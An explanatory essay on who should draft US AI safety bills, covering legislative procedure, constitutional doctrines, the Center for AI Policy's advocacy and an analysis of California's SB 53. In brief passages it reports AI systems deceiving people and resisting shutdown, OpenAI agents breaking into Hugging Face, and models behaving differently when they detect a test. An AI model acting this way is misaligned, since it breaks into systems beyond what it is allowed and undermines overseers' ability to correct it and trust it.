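# Who should write AI safety bills, and what independent critics of those bills contribute

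## How a bill is written, checked and challenged

An AI safety bill is a proposed law that would place duties on the developers of advanced AI systems to prevent severe harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. It might require a company to test a model before release or to report serious incidents to a government office. The drafter has to understand AI well enough to say which models the law covers and which tests are worth running, and law and government well enough to foresee what a court will strike down and what a small agency can enforce. Few people have both kinds of knowledge, because AI researchers and the people who write statutes seldom learn each other's field. In the United States, AI safety groups now draft bills themselves. These are organisations that aim to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, and many have technical researchers among their founders or staff.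 Policy analysts at think tanks, universities, legal institutes and newsletters assess the bills in public.

### From idea to courtroom

Anyone may write a bill, but only a legislator can introduce it. Outsiders who want a law therefore often write a model bill, which is complete statutory text, and offer it to any legislator willing to introduce it. In California, an outside group can be a bill's recognised sponsor, meaning that it proposes the bill, often drafts it and works for its passage. The legislator who introduces the bill is called its author. In Congress, the sponsor is the member who introduces the bill. Before a bill is introduced, only the drafters and the people they choose to show it to can catch mistakes, which is one reason some legislators first publish a discussion draft and invite comments.

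The text then normally goes to an Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn legislators' proposals into statutory text. The California Legislature has one, as does each chamber of Congress. The House office does not serve the public directly, so an AI safety group with a draft has to find a Representative first. At a member's request, its lawyers will write a bill from scratch or advise on "drafts of legislation prepared by others", a service that the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress* lists among the office's functions.

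These lawyers deal with constitutional and statutory questions, but they don't judge policy. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Career Opportunities* page tells applicants that they must stay impartial about policy and care only whether the text matches what the member wants. A lawyer there can warn that a clause probably violates the First Amendment or contradicts another section. The same lawyer will not call the bill a bad idea, and has no particular reason to notice that a compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which a bill's duties apply) is a hundred times too low. Federal law also puts the office's advice under attorney-client confidentiality, so outside critics cannot see its warnings.

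How much checking a draft gets depends on workload. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, told House appropriators that his office prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–24, nearly three for every one that members introduced. The office had 73 attorneys in April 2025, up from 47 in 2018, but their average experience had fallen from 15.5 years to 12.1. It had also opened a "formatting only" track, which lays out a member's existing text as a bill without legal review. A member could therefore introduce an outside group's model bill before any House lawyer had read it for errors. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* explains that the office gives priority to bills close to a committee markup (where a committee amends a bill and votes on it), a floor vote or a conference between the two chambers. Most bills never reach those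 stages.

The mistakes that these lawyers look for are often mundane but consequential. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, a 2026 summary of reporting by Politico, describes a bill that defines "state" as the 50 states and so excludes Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. The lawyers also look for wrong references to existing statutes. Burke testified in March 2026 that text from outside bodies, whether written by a human or a computer, often takes significantly longer to review and revise, so a ready-made draft may not save the legislature work.

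A committee considers the bill next. In California, staff publish a committee analysis before a policy committee hears the bill, and this is the most careful official reading that the public gets to see. It explains the bill, points out its faults and lists who supports and opposes it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) is a 38-page analysis of an early version of SB 1047, a bill about frontier models (the most capable AI models). In a footnote, the staff reported that the words "in 2024" were still in the definition of a covered model, although the drafters of earlier amendments had meant to remove them. The error matters because the definition decides which models the bill applies to.

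The same staff compared several existing definitions of AI, including those of a federal statute and the state privacy agency, and quoted the Congressional Research Service on why AI is hard to define. A definition has to be broad enough that the law still applies as the technology changes, and narrow enough that a company can tell whether the law covers it.

Congressional committees also publish reports, but generally only on bills they have approved, and most bills never get a hearing. Stockwell (2026) told appropriators in *FY2027 Appropriations Priorities* that committee staffing and funding have declined. Stockwell was writing for the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank.

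Amendments can introduce mistakes as well as fix them. By Burke's account, the defence authorisation bill for 2025 grew from 1,008 pages to 1,484 in the House after members agreed to 338 amendments. State bills are shorter, but late amendments can leave less time to check them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill that succeeded SB 1047, warns that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions because the latest amendments had gone into print late the week before. California's constitution requires the final text to be public for 72 hours before the last vote, so a critic may have three days to check a rewritten bill.

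Both chambers then have to pass identical text, and in the US Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. At this point members are deciding whether they want the law, and few read closely for drafting errors. The president or governor signs or vetoes the bill, usually after hearing from the departments that would enforce it, and a two-thirds vote of both chambers can override a veto. Governor Gavin Newsom's veto stopped SB 1047 after both chambers had passed it.

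Drafting continues after a bill is signed. Many statutes leave detail to an agency, which proposes rules, takes public comments and then issues final rules. Companies and outside experts can point out at this stage that a requirement makes no technical sense, though the agency cannot correct the statute itself. Federal agencies have also had less room to fix vague wording since 2024, when the Supreme Court, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Stockwell concludes that agencies can no longer rely on powers that Congress only implied. If a drafter writes "appropriate safeguards" and expects a regulator to define the phrase, a judge may end up defining it instead.

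The last stage is a lawsuit, in which a company or trade association that the law affects can ask a court to block it, often before it takes effect. Judges decide whether the legislature had the power to pass the law and what its words mean, not whether it is sensible. They will not rewrite the law to make it work.

No step in this process requires anyone who has built an AI system to read the bill. Such people may take part as sponsors, witnesses or commenters, but only if they volunteer or someone invites them.

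### Constitutional, workable, wise

Critics of AI bills apply three tests, and a bill can pass any two of them and fail the third.

A bill is constitutional if the legislature has the power to pass it and it violates no protected right. Suppose a state required researchers to get a board's approval before publishing any paper on the weaknesses of AI models. Even if the board were competent and the policy prevented some harm, a court would almost certainly strike down the law.

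A bill is workable if people can understand its duties and comply with them, and if the bodies it names can enforce them. Suppose a bill ordered the state fire marshal to inspect every new AI model within ten days of release, counted every modified copy as a new model, and gave the marshal no money or staff for the inspections. The bill would not threaten anyone's rights, but the inspections would not happen.

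A bill is wise if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the loss of whatever else the legislature might have done. Suppose a state banned hospitals from using AI to read scans. Hospitals would know exactly how to obey and inspectors could check that they did, but if the software finds tumours that radiologists miss, the ban would lead to deaths.

A constitutional lawyer can say a good deal about the first test without knowing much about AI. Judging whether a bill is workable requires knowledge of both the agency and the technology. Well-informed people who agree on the facts still disagree about whether a bill is wise, because the answer depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they would give up to avoid it.

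### The legal doctrines

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech from the government, is the source of two common objections to AI safety bills. One is that a bill imposes a prior restraint, a government rule that forbids speech before it occurs. US courts rarely allow prior restraints. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A bill that makes developers get permission before releasing a model is open to this objection if releasing a model counts as speech. Federal appeals courts held around the turn of the century that source code can be speech. It is less clear whether a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, can be speech, because no human wrote them and hardly anyone can read them.

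Compelled speech is the opposite problem, a rule that forces someone to say something. States may generally make businesses disclose plain facts about their products, but judges are more sceptical when the required statement involves opinion or controversy. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Opponents can make a similar argument against a bill that makes AI developers publish their views on catastrophic risk.

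A court can strike down a law for violating due process if it is so vague that ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or so loose that officials can enforce it however they like. Judges are strictest when the law carries criminal penalties or affects speech. A bill that made it a crime to release an "unsafe" model but didn't define "unsafe" would be easy to challenge.

State bills face a further limit. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than it benefits its own residents. Developers usually release a model in all fifty states at once, so this is a natural objection for opponents of state AI laws to raise. It became harder to win with in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork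 from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can order it explicitly, or courts can infer it from a conflict between the two. Congress can also set a minimum and let states go further. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that a reworked version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, would do this. A president cannot preempt state law just by ordering it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026).

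Under the major questions doctrine, when a federal agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance, courts look for clear words from Congress granting that power. In 2022 the Supreme Court used the doctrine to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's power to regulate carbon emissions from power plants. A federal bill that told an existing agency to "protect the public from technological hazards" would probably not let it license AI developers, so drafters who want licensing should write it into the bill.

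Severability determines how much of a law survives when a court strikes down one part. Judges ask whether the rest can operate alone and whether the legislature would have wanted it to. The legislature can state that intent in a severability clause, often a single sentence. If the drafter forgets the clause, a successful challenge to a bill's disclosure rules is more likely to void its whistleblower protections too.

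### How many bills become law

Very few bills get far enough for these doctrines to matter. In the Congress of 2021–22, members introduced 9,709 bills in the House, by Burke's figures, and 5,428 bills and joint resolutions in the Senate, according to Brookings (2024). The National Archives' *Previous Sessions of Congress Public Law Numbers* lists 362 laws from that Congress, about 2.4% of the number introduced. The Congress of 2025–26 had enacted 138 laws by 3 November 2026, going by the numbering in the National Archives' *Public Laws*. Two days later, House bill numbers alone had reached 10,960, according to LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* tracker. The 2.4% somewhat understates how much gets through, because Congress often folds one bill's text into a larger one, such as the annual defence bill.

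States pass a larger share of their bills than Congress does. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker from MultiState, a company that follows state bills for clients, reports that on average under 15% of state bills on all subjects become law. It counted 1,208 state AI bills in 2025, and 145 of them, or 12%, became law that year. Some of the others could still pass, because 23 states let bills carry over into 2026. MultiState counted 107 AI bills in Congress in 2024, but its 2025 tally covers only the states.

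Engine, an advocacy group for startups, reports more than 1,500 state AI bills across 45 states in 2026 (*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026). Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, counted 109 state AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025 and 159 in all of 2025. His total for 2025 differs from MultiState's because trackers disagree about what counts as an AI bill. MultiState's definition includes study committees and self-driving cars. Most of the laws counted have little to do with severe risk. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), using an earlier MultiState count of 1,136 bills and 136 laws for 2025, found that only 26 of the laws directly regulated AI companies.

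These rates also matter for judging critics. Someone who predicted that each state AI bill in 2025 would not become law that year would have been right 88% of the time without reading any of them.

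## The case for AI researchers drafting bills themselves

No stage of the legislative process requires anyone who understands AI to take part, so some people in AI safety want AI researchers to write the bills. Jason Green-Lowe makes the fullest case for this in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts from 2025. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington nonprofit that wrote a model bill and lobbied Congress for it until the money ran out that year. He wants researchers to write fewer papers and more bills. He mostly means those who study AI governance, which covers the laws, standards and institutions that might control AI.

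Green-Lowe argues that the value of a movement's policy work is roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. When P is close to zero, raising Q achieves almost nothing, and he thinks AI safety is in that position in Washington. He estimates that the field has at least three governance researchers for every advocate. The result is what he calls "orphaned" policies, ideas that somebody has published but nobody has fleshed out or shown to an official who could act on them.

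He calculated the ratio from organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages, counting the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates in the United States, or 3.6 to one. He left out technical AI researchers and his own ten employees. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Outsiders can't easily check the count because he did not publish the list, as some of the organisations prefer a low profile. Tristan Williams, a former research fellow at the Center, puts the ratio nearer five to one in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025).

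Even if Green-Lowe's count is right, it mainly supports hiring more lobbyists. He classed policy analysts as researchers, so a think-tank employee who drafts model bills full-time would probably count as a researcher. He needs a separate argument that researchers can draft bills and would learn something by doing it.

### Learning to draft

Green-Lowe thinks bill drafting is easier to learn than researchers suppose. A $50 textbook teaches the style, free guides cover the basics, and existing documents serve as templates. Researchers can use a language model to find passages that need work. Congressional staff forgive small formatting errors, and the Office of Legislative Counsel makes the final edits. A useful bill may run to only three pages, so it is easier to get comments on than an academic paper.

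That is plausible for the format of a bill, but less so for the law. A computer scientist won't learn from a guide to legislative style that a licensing clause may be a prior restraint, and the lawyers who could point this out work for members of Congress and have little time. Green-Lowe needed such help less than most because, according to his biography from the Center for AI Policy, he has a Harvard law degree and more than a decade's experience as a product safety litigator and compliance counsellor. His career is decent evidence that a lawyer can learn enough about AI to draft a bill, but he makes a different claim to researchers.

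Green-Lowe is more convincing when he argues that drafting a bill makes researchers work out the details of their proposals. Someone drafting a bill that requires owners of advanced chips to register their location has to decide which department collects the reports, how often, on which chips and with how many staff, all of which a paper suggesting the same policy can leave out. In Green-Lowe's example, the Department of Energy hires three full-time agents to analyse annual reports on two named models of Nvidia chip, which gives critics a specific number to dispute if they think three is too few.

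The Center had to make this kind of choice when it proposed a new federal office for AI safety. Congressional staff kept asking which Cabinet department would run it. The team studied the organisation charts of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that publishes voluntary guidance on AI risk, was an obvious candidate. But NIST is not a regulator, and its employees told the Center that it did not want to host enforcement. The Center concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office, and Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same solution in December 2024. Green-Lowe doubts that a literature review would have revealed NIST's preferences, since academics seldom write about them. He is probably right, though a former Commerce official could also have told the team.

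He doesn't insist on statutory text in every case. He praises a white paper by the Federation of American Scientists on an early warning system for AI because it includes a budget, a staffing estimate, a home for the new office and a step-by-step account of who does what. Legislative Counsel could turn a paper like that into a bill.

### Three orphaned policies

Green-Lowe lists eleven orphaned policies. Several, such as a promise in a company's charter to share windfall profits, would not need a bill.

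Compulsory insurance is supposed to make reckless developers pay higher premiums, because their insurer would have to pay for a disaster. One of the Center's co-founders strongly favoured it, yet Green-Lowe admits that the Center never worked out how much cover to require. Nor had anyone settled the deductible, the harms covered, the exclusions, or the reinsurance needed to keep the insurer solvent after an enormous claim. These details determine what the law does. A developer worth hundreds of billions would hardly notice a $10 million minimum, while a $1 trillion minimum would amount to a ban because no insurer would sell the policy. Green-Lowe suggests asking an actuary to price a sample policy, which is good advice, but it means that the hardest part of this bill calls for someone who knows insurance.

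The antitrust waiver would let AI companies agree on minimum safety standards. Without one, competitors who meet to change their business practices risk prosecution. Green-Lowe traces the proposal to a 2021 paper from LawAI, a legal think tank. By his account, most people doubt that the companies are really afraid of prosecution, but the risk gives executives a convenient reason to tell engineers not to pursue an agreement. Nobody had drafted the letter that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division would sign, or established whether the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could host binding talks instead. The department already issues letters stating whether it intends to challenge a plan that companies describe to it, but these do not stop state attorneys general or private parties from suing, so full protection would take an act of Congress. Green-Lowe's account leaves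 out this problem, but a drafter would soon run into it.

Compute monitoring means tracking large clusters of AI chips so that the government knows who could train a dangerous model. In a 2023 paper, the researcher Yonadav Shavit calculated how often inspectors would need to visit. It remained unclear who the inspectors would be, what penalties a company would face for refusing them, and who would pay for the new hardware. Green-Lowe also wanted to know which features the chips should have (a location tracker, a record of their computations, a remote off switch), but found no concrete estimates of each one's cost or development time.

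Of the three policies, this one received the most attention from people drafting bills. The Center's model bill required large chip wholesalers to report their sales, and in 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on export-controlled chips within six months of passage. The Center endorsed the act, although Green-Lowe wrote that it wasn't totally clear how the verification would work. A bill can therefore leave a technical question as open as a paper does, if its author is willing to let someone else answer it.

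In 2025, California and New York went on to enact frontier AI laws that address other parts of AI safety. These laws do not require insurance or chip tracking, and no state can waive federal antitrust law. In September 2025, Williams knew of no advocacy group that was still developing a concrete legislative framework like the one the Center had drafted.

### The Center for AI Policy

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center in June 2023. Green-Lowe joined as legislative director and later became executive director. Much of the original team soon moved on to other projects. Co-founder Thomas Larsen left in spring 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and preferred research and forecasting to the work the Center needed. By 2025 the staff of ten included three people who had each worked on Capitol Hill for at least a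 decade.

The Center held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and Green-Lowe's recollections of those meetings are the best evidence for his view that advocates are scarce. In December 2024, at least five offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover employees of AI developers. One Representative did not know that humans can't simply read a language model's reasoning off its internals. A district office director asked for something explaining what a data centre was. Green-Lowe guesses that the average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Staff tended to stare blankly and end the meeting when they heard about a ban on superintelligence research, but they invited the Center back when it proposed mandatory security audits. Staff also wanted to know what other groups thought of a proposal,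 which few researchers would think to find out.

Green-Lowe points out that none of this required advanced research. It didn't require a finished bill either. When Williams asks whether the Center's work had any effect, Green-Lowe says that nobody really knows. His clearest examples of success are edits that three congressional offices accepted to their draft bills, such as widening a safety office's powers or protecting its officials' financial independence. The Center kept the offices' names confidential, in keeping with Washington etiquette, and none of the three bills passed.

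Those successes fit poorly with Green-Lowe's ranking of different kinds of work. He places drafting two steps away from changing what AI companies do, and commentary on other people's proposals at least three. Because the field has so few advocates, he doubts that anyone should write such commentary full-time, such as arguments about the right compute threshold. He means published papers, whereas the Center took its suggestions directly to the offices. Still, those offices accepted criticism of text they already had, while Congress never took up the Center's own bill.

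In 2024 several donors pledged six-figure sums to the Center for AI Policy after a half-hour call. In 2025 eight funders turned it down, and by May it had about $150,000 left, little more than a month's costs. The Center's *AI Policy Weekly #77* announced that it was closing for lack of funding. It also reported that a colleague at the Center had just finished estimating what the model bill would cost government and industry, which nobody can do for a policy without details.

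The funders gave Green-Lowe little explanation. Some saw better opportunities elsewhere, some had lost faith in politics as a route to AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that the Center was a poor investment. Green-Lowe blames the funders, whose staff are mostly academic researchers and whose procedures he considers too informal. Williams first held a similar view but partly abandoned it after talking to people who knew the funding world. They told him that the Center had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise and a clear direction, and that two founding members had left early. Funders also worried more generally that a clumsy advocate could turn AI safety into a partisan issue, lock in a flawed law or use up the little time staffers have.

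They did fund some advocacy. *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors* reports Williams's finding that Open Philanthropy, one of the eight, had made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, including its lobbying arm. The Center began with people who understood AI risk but not politics, then hired people who understood politics, and ended up short of technical knowledge. It ran out of money before it could teach each group what the other knew.

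### Objections and replies

Some readers of the series objected that a policy pipeline ought to discard most ideas before anyone drafts them, because many promising proposals turn out to be impractical or harmful. Insurance, for example, might make developers more careless because someone else would pay for the damage. One reader thought that only about a third of the eleven orphans were clearly good. Green-Lowe is happy for the field to propose five or ten times as many ideas as it drafts, but he objects to it spending five or ten times as many hours on proposing as on drafting, since having an idea should be quick and drafting is the hard part. He adds that no organisation compares the ideas, picks a few and writes them up. This is a good reply, and the NIST episode strengthens it, because trying to draft a bad idea can expose its flaws faster than writing another paper about it.

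A harder objection is that a bad bill can damage a good cause. The policy analyst Anton Leicht has argued that when even California cannot enact a fairly modest AI safety bill, legislators elsewhere may conclude that the case for one is weak. Green-Lowe answers that a serious bill will meet opposition whenever it is introduced. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and some of them would almost certainly notice an AI bill, however late it came. On partisanship, he thinks about four hours of training per person would prevent most blunders, and he advises advocates to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties.

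These answers address the timing and manners of advocacy more than faults in the text. Green-Lowe argues that almost any AI safety law would improve on having none, and that the news and the strength of a coalition affect a bill's chances more than its exact quality does. He would rather make many reasonable attempts than one perfect one. He calculates that if a human life is worth $1 million, a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion, while the Center's policies would cost industry about $1 billion a year and government $60 million. The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1% is an assumption, and a drafting error could lower it. A law that a court strikes down, or that misses the dangerous models, might prevent no deaths. In his own formula Q can be zero or negative, and then a larger P does no good or makes matters worse. Green-Lowe also chose to lobby Congress partly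 because it rarely repeals its laws, which is a reason to draft them carefully.

The last objection is that research has to come first. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that there was no consensus on how to respond to advanced AI, and two years later he endorsed some policies only tentatively. Green-Lowe thinks that caution is out of date. He argues that researchers already know AI systems sometimes deceive people and resist shutdown, and that this is enough to justify making a company get a second opinion before it releases a billion-dollar model. Waiting would also further delay rules that take years to put in place. He estimated that a bill introduced in May 2025 might produce working rules by October 2027 with massive support, and closer to 2030 without it.

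He makes a strong case for some regulation. But a drafter also needs numbers, and he lists the insurance minimum and the price of a chip's location tracker as unanswered research questions. The researchers he wants to recruit could start by working on those questions, which would be useful even if they drafted no legislation.

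## The case for leaving the drafting to lawyers and legislative staff

The main alternative to Green-Lowe's plan is for researchers to work on those questions and leave the bills to others. Its supporters want people who understand AI to supply facts and judgments, such as what a thief could do with a stolen model, while lawyers and legislative staff write the law. *What Lawyers Can Do for AI Safety*, a post on a forum popular with AI safety groups, lists drafting and the design of enforcement among the skills lawyers can offer. It also describes how lawyers learn in court to expect a well-prepared opponent to hunt for errors in everything they say. Any company that wants to escape a statute will search its text for errors in the same way.

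*AI Safety Policy Needs to Train Legal Practitioners* proposes teaching AI safety to lawyers who already know how companies implement laws. The author, who studied law in London, recalls a barrister who stood in for a regular teacher and taught from his own cases and the handbook he used in court. The college reprimanded him because none of it would be in the exam, though nobody said he was wrong. Drafters likewise learn much of what they know by watching laws fail.

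Political staff and parliamentary officers, however, typically lack technical expertise, according to *Follow the Meta Experts Helping Parliamentarians to Understand Complex Research* (2025).

### Two kinds of expertise

How much each side has to learn depends on what kind of knowledge it needs. Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds in *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). Contributory expertise is enough knowledge to do the work of a field, while interactional expertise is enough to discuss that work competently with the people who do it.

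Harry Collins, a sociologist, acquired the second kind of expertise by spending years among physicists building gravitational-wave detectors. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the necessary noise level, so the four-kilometre instrument only had to be longer. Collins could not have built either machine, but he knew to ask whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the larger instrument would need. It hadn't, and Barish conceded that the new arrangement could add noise, though only of a kind he considered boring to fix.

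The specialists think a researcher needs interactional expertise in law. According to Collins and Evans, conversation can teach someone to understand a practice but not to carry it out. That understanding can be good enough for technical judgments, so a researcher who has it could tell a drafter that a definition misses the dangerous cases, and follow the answer, without being able to write a better definition. The comparison with physics is imperfect because drafters work with words rather than lasers and mirrors, so someone who can argue well about statutory text is probably closer to writing it than Collins was to building a detector.

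Even the lesser kind of expertise takes time to acquire. Collins had spent nearly a decade in the field when he passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a blind question-and-answer test that excluded mathematics. Collins and Evans don't demand that everyone pass such a test, but they warn against an "interactional expertise lite" that people claim without having earned it. They also warn that a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand a science when they don't. A staffer who has just had a half-hour briefing on AI could make this mistake, as could a researcher who has just read a guide to legislation.

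Only one side has to learn the other's language. Collins and Evans draw this from the Chernobyl disaster, when fallout contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in northern England. The farmers knew how sheep grazed and how rainwater moved on the hills, and government scientists knew about radiation. The scientists had to understand the farmers well enough to use their knowledge, which the scientists were reluctant to try, but the farmers did not need to learn radiation science. By the same reasoning, a bill can succeed if the lawyers learn to talk about AI, even if no AI researcher learns to talk about law. The side that learns the other's language is then responsible for combining what both sides know.

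### One clause, nine decisions

An AI safety group might, for example, offer a legislator this sentence: "A developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations shall report a critical safety incident within 15 days."

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the successor to SB 1047, contains an actual legislative version of this rule, which specifies much that the sentence leaves out.

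| Decision | Answer in SB 53 | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| What is an operation? | An integer or floating-point calculation | AI engineer |
| Do fine-tuned versions count? | Yes, and later training adds to the original total | AI engineer and lawyer |
| Who is the developer? | Whoever trained the model or began training it, using that much computation | Lawyer, advised on how companies share training |
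| What is an incident? | Four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm | AI researcher for what can go wrong, legislator for how bad it must be |
| When do the 15 days begin? | When the developer discovers the incident | Lawyer and someone who has investigated incidents |
| Which agency receives reports? | The Office of Emergency Services | Legislative staff |
| Are reports confidential? | They are exempt from the public records law | Lawyer and security engineer |
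| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Legislator, advised by a lawyer |
| Does the state have authority? | The act yields where federal law preempts it | Constitutional lawyer |

The professions already disagree about thresholds. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* criticises proposals to ban any AI that might lead to human extinction, because a regulator has to act before the harm occurs. It calls for clear thresholds instead. But Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, written with a law professor and another computer scientist, warn that computation and model size are often poor proxies for harm. They see the appeal of these proxies, since general-purpose models share few other features that are easy to measure. Legislators have also used spending as a threshold.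 According to Lawfare (2025), SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in June 2025, applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on training runs.

Suppose the drafter had written "10^26 operations per second". The threshold would then measure a computer's speed instead of the total work done in training. The usual abbreviations, FLOPs for the total and FLOPS for the speed, differ only in whether the last letter is capitalized. A cluster performing 10^20 operations a second would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to do 10^26 operations, but it would have to be a million times faster to exceed the mistaken threshold. The law would cover nobody, and a lawyer could check every cross-reference without noticing the error.

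Rules for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, are harder to write because they take both kinds of knowledge. SB 53 adds the computation for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by moving more of the training to the later stages. Suppose a small firm takes a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^22, an increase of 0.005%. The modified model seems to count as a frontier model, but the firm probably doesn't count as a frontier developer, because that definition depends on how much computation the person has used. If the modified copy then causes an incident, the original developer has to report it only if the copy is still one of "its" models, and the act doesn't make clear whether it is.

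A researcher drafting a bill without legal help would be most likely to make a mistake on confidentiality. An incident report might describe a weakness that nobody has fixed, so a sensible researcher would add "reports shall be confidential". But California's constitution requires any statute that limits access to public records to include findings on what interest the limit protects and why that interest needs protecting. A researcher would not learn of this requirement from working on AI. SB 53 includes the findings in a separate section. Without them, a journalist who sued for the reports could argue that the exemption was invalid.

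The definition of an incident matters most to safety. Theft of a model's weights counts as an incident under SB 53's reporting rule only if it results in death or bodily injury. A technical reader would object that a warning is most useful at the time of the theft, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach probably did not meet the definition, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How Should AI Companies Approach Internal Use Reporting Under SB 53?* (2026).

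SB 53 defines the term again for its whistleblower rules, and that definition includes a theft that causes only property damage. The difference may be deliberate, since the second definition helps determine which employees the law protects. Even so, anyone who amends one definition has to consider the other.

Legal specialists also make mistakes. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that large frontier developers must report incidents, while another firm, ZwillGen, says that all frontier developers must. ZwillGen is right, although SB 53's civil penalties for failing to report apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Even the official summary at the top of SB 53 refers to risks from "internet use" of models where the act itself says "internal use".

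Several of these answers changed before the bill passed. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, reports in an earlier version went to the Attorney General, who could also update the definition of a large developer by rule. That version set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 100 deaths, while the final act counts death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A researcher who only submitted a memo at the start would have missed these changes. Collins and Evans argue that people with a stake in a decision can send a proxy, but that experts have to take part themselves, because technical questions keep changing as the work proceeds.

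### Fellows, institutes and legislators

Fellowships put technical people in the offices where staff discuss draft bills. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed its first seven fellows in Congress in 1973, and its programmes there and in federal agencies now have more than 4,000 alumni. TechCongress has placed more than 100 technologists in congressional offices since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, specialises in emerging technology, including AI. Some fellows stay on. Chris Soghoian, a computer security researcher, joined Senator Ron Wyden's office through TechCongress and remained as an adviser.

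Placement counts are weak evidence of whether bills improved. Fellows also start with little authority. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a 2023 interview, ranks interns and fellows last in influence in a congressional office, below the staffer who answers the mail. But a fellow who is the only person in the office able to explain a training run may have more influence over an AI bill than that ranking suggests.

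This is why critics care who pays the fellows. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was financing Horizon fellows in federal departments and on congressional committees that handle AI. Critics thought the arrangement favoured the funder's concern with catastrophic risk over harms such as discrimination. Two months later Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were supporting a group of AI fellows that AAAS had placed in Congress. The programmes reply that donors don't direct the fellows' work. Neither report showed a fellow changing a clause for a donor, but an outsider would struggle to detect that, because offices rarely publish early drafts. A donor could also have influence without giving instructions, by paying for people who already share its view of which risks matter. An opinion piece in Newsday makes the broader point that if professors,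 lobbyists and Bay Area founders are the only people involved, policy will lean towards what they already believed.

Legal institutes instead have lawyers learn about AI. The Institute for Law & AI wrote its explainer on SB 53 for engineers inside AI companies. The act requires only a "summary" of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, and doesn't specify what the summary must contain. But a large developer must obey its own published safety framework, so the institute suggests that engineers press their employers to promise detailed summaries there, which would make the detail binding. It also lists what the summaries should cover, including the model's access to the internet and credentials, and any sign that it behaves differently when it detects a test. Giving this advice takes both a lawyer's reading of the statute and a good working knowledge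 of AI.

The institute also points out that California's emergency office can offer companies a reporting template but probably can't make them use it. An incident report has to include little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. It doesn't have to include logs. A researcher helping to draft the law would have asked for logs, and a lawyer could have added the power to demand them.

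Electing people with technical training would bring technical knowledge into the legislature. In The Stanford Daily's *SB 1047 and the enduring tech-policy divide* (2025), Andrew Bempong, a computer science student, blames the bill's vague language on lawmakers' ignorance of technology, though he concedes that legislators can consult experts. But he also traces the bill to a draft from Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, which complicates his explanation. One of the words he objects to is "reasonable", which lawyers know well because courts apply it every day to doctors and drivers.

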